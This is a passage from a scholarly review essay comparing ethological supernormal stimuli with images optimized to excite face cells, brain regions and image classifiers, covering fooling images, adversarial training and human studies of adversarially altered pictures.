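Chang and Tsao showed 2,000 synthetic faces to two monkeys and recorded from 205 cells. For 32 cells, they compared the axis model with one in which the response depends on distance from a particular face. The axis model explained 57% of the variation in the cells' responses to new faces, and the distance model explained 42%. Noise in the recordings limited any model to about 71%.

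In a stronger test, after finding a cell's axis, they synthesized 144 faces that varied along it and along a direction at right angles to it. Across 22 cells, firing changed strongly along the axis and very little along the other direction, even though the faces at its two ends looked quite different. A bell-shaped detector would have responded less as the face moved away from the detector's centre along either direction.

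The geometric argument applies to these cells too. Among 2,000 random directions in 50 dimensions, the best match with a given axis is about 0.52. A face exactly on the axis, and no farther from the average than the others, would therefore be about twice as far along it as the best face tested. Firing would less than double, because part of it comes from the constant $c_0$. So if the 50 numbers describe what these cells respond to, a search could find a face that excites them more than any of 2,000 realistic faces, yet is within the normal range of distances from the average.

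The code is linear only in suitable coordinates. When Chang and Tsao replaced their shape and appearance measurements with 50 numbers derived directly from the pixels, the axis model explained only about 30% of the variation. A cell's response may therefore change in direct proportion to a change in the width of the face, but follow no simple rule when any one pixel changes.

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga's "Jennifer Aniston" cells, which respond to pictures of one person and to that person's name, had made it plausible that some cells represent individuals. In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) call the idea of one neuron per face a straw man and dispute the claim that the paper "cracked the code" for recognizing individuals. Their objection is about how the brain recognizes a person, whereas the comparison with supernormal stimuli depends only on the shape of single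 cells' responses.

Ponce and colleagues cite work on such axes and suggest that their evolved images might lie on ones that "extend beyond anything the animal would normally encounter". An evolved image would then be like a butterfly dummy that flickers faster than any real butterfly could. But their search changed thousands of numbers at once, and they didn't show for any cell that its evolved image lay beyond the natural range of an identified axis. The image may instead have combined ordinary features in a way that no tested photograph did.

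### Where the ramps might end

Lindsay and colleagues call a preference open-ended if it doesn't decrease within the interval considered. That qualification is useful because ramps have been shown only within the range of stimuli tested. Cartoon eyes can't move beyond the edges of the face, and most of Chang and Tsao's faces were, by design, about as far from the average as real ones.

A cell's firing must level off eventually, and some models include this. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* models face cells with S-shaped curves that rise in one direction and then flatten. If a curve flattens just beyond the natural range, exaggeration increases the response only a little, even though the response never falls.

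A cell's axis may also change when the picture no longer resembles a face. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that cells in face patches use different axes for faces and for other objects. The title of *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* indicates that very extreme caricatures activate regions associated with objects in humans. Extending a face axis far enough may therefore lead to pictures that the brain handles differently, and a straight line fitted to ordinary faces would then wrongly predict the cell's response.

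It's also unclear how much these ramps depend on learning. Some cells' evolved images resembled laboratory staff in masks, which Ponce and colleagues take as a sign that experience plays a major role. That is plausible, since macaques didn't evolve around surgical masks, but a cell with an inborn preference for similar shapes might have produced a similar image. None of the caricature and axis studies controlled which faces the monkeys saw as they grew up.

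Freiwald and colleagues propose a different reason for the ramps. If firing rises steadily with the distance between the eyes, other parts of the brain can read that distance directly from the firing rate. A bell-shaped response gives the same rate on both sides of its peak, so a single cell's rate could correspond to two different distances. On this view, the ramp exists because it is useful for measuring ordinary faces, and the response to impossible faces is a by-product. This fits the shared-cause hypothesis well because it supplies the missing reason for the response to rise. The absence of impossible faces explains why nothing stops it from rising further.

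The cells' preferences fit peak shift less well. If they came from learning to reject some common stimulus, most cells should prefer exaggeration in the same direction, away from that stimulus. But for most features, some cells preferred one extreme and others preferred the other. Iris size was an exception, with a third of all the cells responding most to the largest irises.

### Small networks that learned to recognize mates

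Biologists used artificial networks to study supernormal stimuli long before anyone evolved images to excite neurons. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) trained small networks to recognize signals, using a procedure that imitated natural selection, and found that the networks responded more strongly to exaggerated signals. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response.

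These networks show most directly that one process can produce both effects. Enquist and Arak used them to model an animal's recognition system, but they were also artificial networks that responded most to something outside their training. Their training had not rewarded a preference for longer tails. Enquist and Arak proposed that similar biases in females could drive the evolution of extravagant ornaments.

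The result is less surprising given that each unit in such a network adds up weighted inputs, so its output tends to rise as an input with a positive weight grows. If a longer tail covers more of the network's inputs, and the network has learned that long tails belong to suitable males, an even longer tail is likely to raise the output further. Using these units amounts to choosing the rising detector, from the example at the start of this section, before training begins. A network of bell-shaped units could have learned the same discrimination and shown little or no preference for exaggeration.

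Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, criticized the use of such models to explain ornaments as responses to "inevitable" hidden preferences, focusing on the models' simplicity. A real female has to tell suitable males from many other things, including other species, some of which may have longer tails. The more she has to reject, the fewer ways there are to exaggerate a male's traits and keep increasing her response. Results from a tiny network with little to reject may therefore overstate how often exaggerated preferences arise.

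Proponents can answer part of this criticism with the animal data that Ghirlanda and Enquist reviewed. Animals' responses often keep rising as a sound gets louder, for instance, so the phenomenon isn't an artefact of small networks. But responses to wavelength don't keep rising in this way, so the critics have good reason to reject the word "inevitable".

Some preferences may arise without any training of this kind. Lindsay and colleagues use the term "receiver bias" for preferences that come from the sense organs, later processing in the nervous system or learning. A male fritillary might prefer fast flicker simply because each flash stimulates his eye. If so, the preference need not have developed through telling females from other insects, and the resemblance to a trained network would be superficial.

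### Experiments that would separate the causes

The easiest test, which needs no animals, would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, compare the optimized images with a fixed set of photographs, and repeat the comparison during training. If the advantage of optimized images comes from what training leaves uncorrected, it should start small and grow. If it comes from the number of dimensions, it should be present before training and might shrink as the weights come to match the photographs.

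Another test would change only what a detector has to reject. Three groups of networks would all learn to respond to medium-sized discs, but the first would have to ignore smaller discs, the second larger ones, and the third both. Researchers would then optimize an image for each network's output neuron, holding overall contrast constant.

| Discs the network must ignore | Disc in the optimized image, if learning sets the direction |
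|---|---|
| smaller ones | larger than medium |
| larger ones | smaller than medium |
| both | about medium |

High-dimensional geometry predicts that the optimized images will beat the training pictures in all three groups, but not that the groups will differ in this way. Both causes may well operate at once. The size of the disc would then depend on what the network had to ignore, and the third group's optimized images would still beat its training pictures, perhaps because of odd textures around a disc of ordinary size.

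Researchers could train pigeons or newly hatched chicks on the same task and measure pecks instead of activations. Huff's rats have already behaved as the hypothesis predicts, preferring louder or quieter noise depending on which one went unrewarded. If birds and networks with the same training shifted in the same direction, and both stopped shifting when they had to reject discs on either side, that would be much better evidence for a common cause than the resemblance between a giant egg and an evolved image.

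To study cells in a monkey's cortex, researchers could teach the animal to recognize unfamiliar shapes that vary in one feature over a known range, then record the cells' responses to shapes well past both ends of that range. A bell-shaped response would fall on both sides of its peak, while a ramp would keep rising until the cell reached its maximum firing rate. To find out whether learning produced the ramp, the researchers would also need recordings from before the training and from a second monkey trained to reject shapes at the opposite end.

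## Do optimized images exaggerate real features or exploit accidents of the detector?

A giant green plaster egg is clearly meant to be an egg, but many optimized images resemble nothing in particular. An optimized image exaggerates if it contains more of the features the detector uses to identify real objects, and it exploits an accident if it raises the detector's response through patterns unrelated to those objects.

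How an image looks to people is only indirect evidence of whether it exaggerates real features or exploits accidents of the detector. Tinbergen's banded red rod doesn't look much like a gull's head, but it has the red colour and strong contrast of the patch on a real bill, and chicks peck at it. An image that seems meaningless may likewise contain real features that people fail to notice, and the program that drew an image may be the reason it looks like a face.

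### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

A fooling image is one that a classifier labels with high confidence as an object people do not see in it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved such images for a version of AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Their program kept the best image so far for each category. At each step it picked one of these images at random, mutated it and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher than the current best in any category, it replaced that image.

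The program encoded images in two ways. In the first, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise and mutated independently. In the second, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position. This network combined functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so its images tended to have symmetrical or repeating patterns.

The pixel-by-pixel images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although those for 45 categories reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as natural photographs. A smaller network that recognized handwritten digits was easier to fool. With that network, both kinds of image reached a median of 99.99% within 200 generations, and neither kind looked like digits.

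The patterned images often contained features of their category. The starfish image was orange and blue, the baseball image had red stitching on white, and the remote control had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search needed to produce only the features that set a category apart, not everything a typical member has. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The baseball image, which repeats the stitching but leaves out the ball, is a fairly good example of exaggeration. The missing ball doesn't weaken the comparison with supernormal stimuli, since Tinbergen's rod left out the head.

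High confidence is not the same as a strong response, however. If $a_c$ is the activation of the output neuron for category $c$, the network's confidence in that category is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

where the sum covers all the categories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fooling image gives the baseball neuron an activation of 10 and the other 999 neurons 0. The confidence is 96%. A photograph of a spaniel might give the right neuron an activation of 20, the neuron for a similar breed 18, and the rest 0. The confidence is then only 88%, although the activation is twice as high. A fooling image may therefore show only that the network accepts it, as the greylag geese accepted a gigantic egg, and not that it drives the detector harder than a real object does.

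The formula may also explain why Nguyen and colleagues had the least success with dogs and cats. ImageNet has many similar breeds, and an image that activates the neuron for one breed is likely to activate the neurons for others. They also suggest that the network was harder to fool about these animals because it had trained on more pictures of them.

### Do later networks still show the effect?

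In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one randomly chosen pixel at a time, and keeps each change only if the network's confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 categories.

| Network | Patterned images, original search length | Pixel-by-pixel images, original search length | Pixel-by-pixel images, longer search | Single-pixel changes to a black image |
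|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% | 26% | 99.9% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The images in the last column are black except for scattered coloured dots covering between 1% and 4% of the pixels, so they are hard to describe as exaggerations of anything. The medians don't reflect some failures, since AlexNet's average confidence for these images was only 75%. The newest of the three designs dates from 2020, so the results show that the effect also occurs in designs newer than AlexNet, but not how the latest systems respond.

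If fooling images work because training never penalized the network for responding to them, adding them to the training pictures should help. Gupta and colleagues added 12,000 of them as an extra category. This worked in one case, cutting ResNet-50's median confidence in pixel-by-pixel images from 80% to 3%. The single-pixel search, given three times as many attempts, still reached at least 97% on every network. But they retrained only the last layer, leaving the earlier detectors unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues had trained new digit networks over many rounds, adding fooling images to the training set each time, and could still breed new images that fooled each network. Each round penalizes only the mistakes that the previous search found, which may leave many others.

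The effect also occurs in networks without a fixed list of categories, such as CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Freiberger and Kun (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made single images that scored highly for many different captions, although people found the images unrecognizable or unrelated to the captions. Exaggeration probably doesn't explain this, because one image can hardly exaggerate the distinguishing features of many different things at once. Freiberger and Kun link the weakness to a gap between where CLIP places images and where it places captions in its internal space. An image in that gap might be closer to many captions than any photograph is.

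A researcher can also start from a photograph and remove what people recognize while keeping the network's answer the same. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), the original network still labelled every altered picture correctly. CLIP, standing in for human viewers, got only 33% of the most heavily altered ImageNet pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 61% for pictures with random noise of equal strength. The alterations had removed most of the features CLIP relied on but kept those the network used. CLIP is an imperfect substitute for people, though, as its response to the images of Freiberger and Kun shows.

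### Can people guess the label?

If fooling images contain real features of their categories, people might be able to guess the labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with 48 of the patterned images from the 2015 experiment. They told most participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the machine's label. In one version they instead asked "What is this?" Another experiment used eight of the pixel-by-pixel images, which look like television static.

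They mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated the average share of pictures on which participants agreed with the machine in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
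| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Machine's label among 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Matching static images to labels | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |

The first two columns of figures differ so much because the threshold for "above chance" was low. Someone guessing among 48 labels gets one of 48 pictures right on average, so the method counted anyone with two or more correct answers as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. If everyone guessed at random, 26% would get two or more right and 37% exactly one, so the method would count about 45% of them as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half the pictures.

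The agreement also depended heavily on a few images, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues then took ten images and offered three alternative labels for each, naming objects that shared an obvious visual feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

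They used their own judgement to choose alternatives that would make the task hard, so 28.5% doesn't measure how well people do in general. But the network's 1,000 categories included the same alternatives, and it still gave its label more than 99% confidence.

Agreement also depended on which images were chosen. The 2015 experiment had produced several for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues ran a preliminary study to pick the best and worst for ten categories. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, though the same method had produced both. Dujmović and colleagues also found ways to make images that fooled a network trained on ImageNet while people performed at chance.

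Both teams' results are compatible with exaggeration in some images. An orange curve is a real feature of erupting volcanoes, and people can see it, but they can't tell from it whether they are looking at a volcano or a lighter. The two-label result shows that many fooling images contain such features, but not that these features produced the network's confidence, because the same image may also contain patterns that people overlook. For the images on which people did no better than chance, there is no sign of a shared feature.

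### Images bred by face cells

The same question arises for living cells. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used the genetic search described earlier to evolve images for cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. They compared 39 images evolved for face cells with 47 evolved for cells that preferred other things. They counted a recording site as a face cell if its average response to faces was at least three times its average response to other objects. The images evolved for face cells drove them about as strongly as photographs of faces did.

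People judged the images in six experiments. In one, they said whether each image contained a face, and in another they rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5. As a control, the team had the image generator redraw photographs of faces as closely as it could.

| Picture | People who saw a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| The generator's copies of face photographs | 84% | 3.1 |
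| Images evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

In an open-ended test, people most often called the images optimized for face cells "monkey" (14%) and used "face" only 4% of the time. When people were asked to click on the mouth, their clicks were more scattered than on real faces.

Bardon and colleagues conclude that these cells respond to visual features that usually occur in faces, rather than representing faces as a category. Their results for natural pictures support this. Face cells fired more to pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. The more strongly a cell preferred faces, the more closely its firing followed the ratings, even among pictures of non-face objects. But the evolved images caused strong firing despite their low ratings.

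The generator's copies show that it can draw a face, which rules out the simplest objection. But a genetic search guided by noisy neural firing might still not have found one. The team made the copies by a more precise method, adjusting the generator's input until the pixels matched a photograph. The search may have stopped at a picture with the right parts before reaching one with the parts in the right arrangement.

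The people were also judging images made for monkeys' cells. The first five experiments left out photographs of monkey faces to avoid making people think of monkeys, so they don't directly compare the images with the faces a monkey knows best. A monkey also can't tell us whether it sees a face. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* points out that monkeys tend to look at small round shapes whether or not these form a face, and may find the separate parts as face-like as the whole. That study used objects that look like faces to people, and the cells responded mainly to the objects' parts.

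Evidence from real faces also suggests that parts matter. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports an experiment that swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic pictures of monkeys. Cells in two face patches near the front of the cortex responded mostly to individual features and hardly at all to particular combinations. If face cells detect eye-like spots and rounded outlines, an image full of these may exaggerate real features of faces without looking like a face. But arrangement probably matters in the middle face patch, the region whose face cells were used to evolve images. In Freiwald's recordings from that patch, features had more effect in a whole face than alone.

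### What the search allows the image to look like

The image prior also affects how natural an optimized image looks. Wang and Ponce's texture and object generators produced quite different images that often activated the same inferotemporal sites equally strongly, so the object generator's images looked realistic largely because of the generator.

The face-cell experiment can help estimate how much a prior contributes. People reported a face in 19% of their answers about images evolved for face cells, and in 11% of their answers about images evolved for other cells using the same generator and search. They therefore reported faces more than half as often when no face cell guided the search. This may be due to the generator, people's readiness to see faces, or features that both groups of cells prefer.

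Removing the prior creates the opposite problem. Suppose a detector adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of +1 or −1, and each pixel runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the favourable direction adds 100 to the total, though nobody would notice the change. A clearly visible patch that brightens 100 pixels by 0.5 adds at most 50. A search free to adjust every pixel will therefore tend to fill the image with fine texture.

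Bladon and Bent tried to avoid both problems when they made their image predicted to produce about four times a portrait's response in the human face area. They used no generator and restricted the main search to coarse, greyscale images. All five runs, from different starting points, produced facial features. Because no generator supplied these features, they are better evidence about the model than a generator's face would be.

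When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the program had three times as many numbers to adjust. The face remained visible, but it gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture that they call adversarial, meaning that it raises the predicted response by exploiting the model. The predicted response hardly changed, from 0.339 in greyscale to 0.343 in colour. They infer that part of the colour image's predicted response comes from the texture. That is plausible, but the totals don't show how much. One could estimate this by blurring the texture away and measuring how far the prediction falls.

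Starting with a coarse image and adding detail later also helped. In a separate comparison, this raised the ratio of the face area's predicted response to the other regions' average from 3.6 to 13.3. The researchers' explanation is that the program has to settle on a large-scale structure before it can use fine texture.

Limiting colour and detail is an image prior, although a much weaker one than a generator trained on photographs. It can't add a specific feature such as a nose, but it favours large, smooth shapes over texture. The choice of which images to show also matters. The run with the highest predicted response didn't give the most face-like image, and Bladon and Bent replaced one image in their main display with the clearest face they had obtained. They recommend choosing examples by eye. This is reasonable for illustrating a region's preferences, but it makes the strongest images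 look more natural than they are.

For other regions, the natural objects were harder to see. The image for an area that responds to places consisted of parallel straight lines, which are consistent with buildings but don't depict one. The image for a motion area had streaks like those in a photograph of something moving fast, even though the model received only a still picture. Both images might exaggerate real features, but someone who saw only the images would probably not guess which regions they were made for.

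### Training the network to ignore small changes

A constraint on the network itself can have a similar effect. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. Written as a formula, the weights it aims for are

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

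Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is a training picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change to the pixels no larger than $\varepsilon$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the network's error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pictures. Ordinary training leaves out the search for the $\delta$ that makes the error largest.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks using gradient ascent without an image prior. In ordinary networks, the optimized image usually looked much like the starting picture or contained abstract patterns. In adversarially trained networks, recognizable features appeared, and a given neuron produced the same feature from different starting pictures. The natural photographs that activated the neuron most also contained that feature.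 This is good evidence of exaggeration, because it links the optimized image to what the neuron responds to in ordinary use. A similar comparison in the mouse visual cortex also supports exaggeration, since natural patches closely resembled the optimized images.

Staddon's argument about eggs may explain why the training has this effect. Adversarial training corrects the network's mistakes on slightly altered versions of each photograph as well as on the photograph itself. It's as if a gull regularly met bad eggs that differed slightly from good ones in every direction. The corrections cover only small changes, but Engstrom and colleagues found that they affected the network's responses to pictures far outside that range.

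Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same improvement with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to its input rather than by searching for the worst change. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the improvement to robustness against changes that make a picture look less like a natural image. If a network largely ignores such changes, the changes that still affect it will tend to keep the picture natural. Its gradients then resemble those that a diffusion model uses to generate a picture from noise.

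Robust training in effect moves the image prior from the search into the network, as Engstrom and colleagues describe it. The researcher chooses changes that people ignore and trains the network to ignore them too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, and that earlier researchers needed extra techniques to get recognizable images from them. Robust networks show that a detector's optimized image can exaggerate visible features of real objects, but not that ordinary networks rely on the same features, because robust training changes which features a network uses.

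### Real features that people cannot see

Robust networks are usually a little less accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the patterns they learn to ignore were useful. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 by making tiny changes to pictures so that a trained network mislabelled them, then training a second network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. A picture that anyone would call a cat might be labelled a dog. Although the second network had never trained on a correctly labelled picture, it could label new, unaltered photographs correctly.

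The second network must have learned from the tiny changes, because the visible content of the pictures would have led it to the wrong answers. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the changes contained patterns that also occur in natural photographs and help identify what the photographs show. Critics replied that the labels came from the first network, so the second might have learned only what the first had already learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that those patterns were all the second network could have learned about from the first.

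If they're right, an optimized image may look like noise and still exaggerate something real. Animals, too, may respond to real features that people can't see. Many have four types of colour-sensitive cell where most people have three, so a patch of feathers that looks dull to us may have strong colour contrast for a female bird choosing a mate. A difference in colour vision may also be why laughing gulls preferred real eggs to Noble and Lehrman's painted copies.

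A useful pattern may also be an artefact, a regular effect of how a detector processes the world. The horn of an approaching train sounds higher than it would if the train stood still. This shift can mislead a listener about the horn's pitch, but someone who understands it can use it to calculate the train's speed. Some patterns in optimized images could likewise be reproducible and even informative, but easily mistaken for properties of the object. To decide how to treat them, we need to understand how the network produces them, which we can't learn from the picture alone.

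One check is to test the same image on networks with different designs. Nguyen and colleagues found that some fooling images received at least 99.99% confidence from two different networks, while others worked only on the network that had guided the search. Images that work on only one network probably exploit its quirks. Those that work on both may contain real features, but networks trained on the same photographs could also share an artefact. A stronger test would measure the pattern in new photographs, without using a network, and check whether it predicts the object.

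## Does a stronger response in one neuron mean a stronger reaction from the whole system?

Even if an optimized image contained only real features and made a face cell fire twice as fast as any photograph does, we still wouldn't know how the monkey would react. Ethologists measured behavior, such as which egg a gull rolled into its nest. Most experiments on optimized images have instead measured single neurons, at a stage between the stimulus and the behavior.

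### Between a neuron and an action

An action usually depends on many neurons, some that favour it and some that oppose it. In the simplest case, the drive towards the action is

$$D = \sum_i a_i\, r_i - \sum_j b_j\, q_j$$

Here $r_i$ are the firing rates of the neurons that favour the action, $q_j$ are the rates of those that oppose it, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their weights. The animal acts when $D$ passes a threshold.

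Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 neurons for approach fire at 10 spikes per second, 100 neurons for avoidance fire at 8, and every weight is 1. Then $D$ is 1,000 − 800 = 200. An image that doubles the rate of one approach neuron raises $D$ to 210, or by only 5%. If the same image also adds one spike per second to every avoidance neuron, $D$ falls to 110, and the animal is less likely to approach than before. The largest dummy eggs may have had this effect on herring gulls, if Baerends's group was right that the eggs frightened them.

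A search that scores images by the firing of many neurons, like the one Ponce and colleagues ran on whole arrays, partly avoids this problem. But an array covers a small patch of cortex and doesn't record the opposing neurons elsewhere.

The threshold can also change. Motivation, arousal, attention and recent experience all affect whether a releaser triggers a response, according to *Visuomotor Transformations Underlying Hunting Behavior in Zebrafish*. In *Experience, circuit dynamics, and forebrain recruitment in larval zebrafish prey capture*, young zebrafish that had never met live prey hunted it less often than experienced fish, but when they did respond, their brain activity looked much the same. Tinbergen's chicks also habituated, pecking less at a head they had seen too often. Their detectors for red might have adapted, or a later stage might have stopped acting on an unchanged signal,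 and peck counts can't distinguish these explanations.

### From the toad's behaviour to its neurons

The common toad is one of the few animals in which researchers have traced a releaser from behaviour to recorded neurons. Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neuroethologist, moved cardboard shapes around toads and counted how often the toads turned towards them. They turned often towards a narrow strip moving lengthwise, like a crawling worm. They rarely or never turned towards the same strip when it moved at the same speed but at right angles to its length. Small squares also attracted toads, but large ones made them back away.

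Ewert then recorded from cells along the visual pathway. Cells in the retina responded to small moving objects but didn't distinguish between the two strips as the toad did. One class of cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fired most to the worm-like strip, less to a square and least to the crosswise strip, which matched the toads' order of preference. Other cells, in the neighbouring pretectal thalamus, responded most to large objects, and Ewert proposed that they inhibited the tectal cells.

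Lesions support this proposal. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* reports, in a comparison with zebrafish, that toads with damage to that region hunt large objects they would normally avoid. The object hasn't changed, so the stronger reaction must come from the loss of opposing signals. If something similar restrains a gull near a huge egg, a recording from its egg detectors alone would predict more attraction than the gull shows.

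The strength of the tectal cells' responses to different shapes closely matches the toad's ranking of those shapes, but it matches less closely what a toad does on a given occasion, which also depends on where the object is and whether the toad is ready to feed. Ewert concluded that no single type of cell triggers prey catching and that the toad needs a combination of signals.

A cell's preferred stimulus may also suggest a role the cell doesn't have. *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* describes cells in the frog's retina that respond to objects one to three degrees wide, which their discoverers thought might be "bug detectors". But rabbits, which don't hunt insects, have retinal cells that respond only to slowly moving targets less than one degree wide. The same signal can serve different behaviours, depending on how later stages of processing use it.

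Even neurons that fire just before an action may not cause it. In the zebrafish experiments, cells in the feeding centre became active before the fish turned both eyes inwards, the first movement of a hunt, but also when prey was present and no hunt followed. When the researchers used a toxin to silence these cells, the fish did not spend significantly less time with their eyes turned in. Too little toxin may have reached the cells, or other pathways may matter more. Unlike in toads, the pretectum in zebrafish seems to promote hunting rather than hold it back.

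Some neurons are much more closely linked to action. *The visuomotor transformations underlying target-directed behavior* examined tectal cells in seven zebrafish larvae and grouped them by whether they fired with escape, freezing or hunting. On average, each group responded only during its own behaviour, and just four cells belonged to two groups. An image that excited the hunting cells would be more likely to affect behaviour than one that excited a face cell. But these cells fire when the fish acts, so an image might not excite them unless the fish was already about to hunt.

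### Pictures that change what people report

Researchers can't search for images that excite a person's neurons as freely as they can in a monkey, but they can show people images optimized on a network. Elsayed and colleagues did this with 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They altered photographs slightly so that networks would mislabel them, and computed each change on several networks at once because changes that fool several networks are more likely to work on another system. They also gave every network a first layer that blurred the parts of the picture farther from the centre of gaze, as the eye does.

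Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by ten random high-contrast patterns that cut short its processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. In the most informative condition, neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog" and still have to choose between cat and dog. People picked the intended answer more often than the 50% expected by chance for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables.

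Participants also made more mistakes when the program had altered a real cat towards "dog". As a control, the team turned the same pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph, which degrades the picture about as much without making it more like the other animal. The team kept the changes small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the original object correctly, so the effect is a slight bias in hurried judgements.

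Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained a much larger effect with adversarially trained networks. They limited the total size of the change $\delta$ to a picture made up of 150,528 numbers:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528} \delta_i^2} \;\le\; 30$$

If each number runs from 0 to 1, this allows the program to change all of them by about 0.08, or a tenth of them by about 0.24. These changes are smaller than the usual difference between two photographs, but large enough to draw visible features.

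People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. When a robust network was used to disrupt the original category, about 90% of their answers no longer matched it. When the network was used to shift the picture toward a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had no such targeted effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal. The disruption varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing can't explain it.

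Starting from other pictures gave similar results: 51% for photographs of the same categories from a different source, 55% for pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. People usually needed about twice as much change as the networks for the same disruption.

These are strong effects on judgement, but they don't show a stronger-than-natural reaction. People chose the intended animal for 60% of the altered pictures, and they would presumably choose the correct animal for nearly every clear photograph, so by this measure the altered pictures are the weaker stimulus. The task couldn't have shown a stronger-than-natural reaction, because clear photographs would already score close to 100%. The gulls, by contrast, chose between a dummy egg and a real one. The equivalent for people would be to ask which of two pictures looks more like a dog, with the best dog photographs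 among the options, or to measure a reaction that has no such ceiling.

Emotional reactions might offer such a measure. PsyPost's *AI can generate images that are just as effective at triggering human emotions as traditional photographs* describes 847 generated pictures meant to evoke twelve states such as awe and anger. It reports that they worked as well as photographs, but no better. However, researchers had made the pictures from written descriptions of existing photographs and had not searched for images that would produce a stronger reaction.

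### Whole regions of the human brain

Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, can at least show whether an image excites a large population of human neurons. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) compared synthetic images with photographs chosen to produce strong responses. They used existing recordings from eight people to build models that predict how strongly a brain region will respond to a picture. For each of three regions, which respond to faces, bodies and written words respectively, they selected the 40 photographs out of 72,000 with the highest predicted responses. They also used a version of BigGAN, which generates realistic pictures, to make 40 synthetic images per region with the highest predicted responses.

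Six new participants then viewed both sets in a scanner, along with pictures predicted to have an average effect. The best pictures of each kind excited their target region significantly more than the average ones. Between the best photographs and the best synthetic images, the results were mixed:

| Region | Stronger response |
|---|---|
| Main face area (target) | no significant difference |
| Main body area (target) | no significant difference |
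| Main word area (target) | photographs |
| Face area at the front of the temporal lobe | synthetic images |
| A second body area | synthetic images |
| Another face area and a second word area | photographs |

The synthetic images drew stronger responses than the best photographs only in two regions that they were not designed to target. In both regions, the photographs chosen as the best had drawn no stronger responses than the average ones, so they were a weak comparison. The models had selected those photographs for the main face and body areas, and the full set of 72,000 may have included better ones for these two regions.

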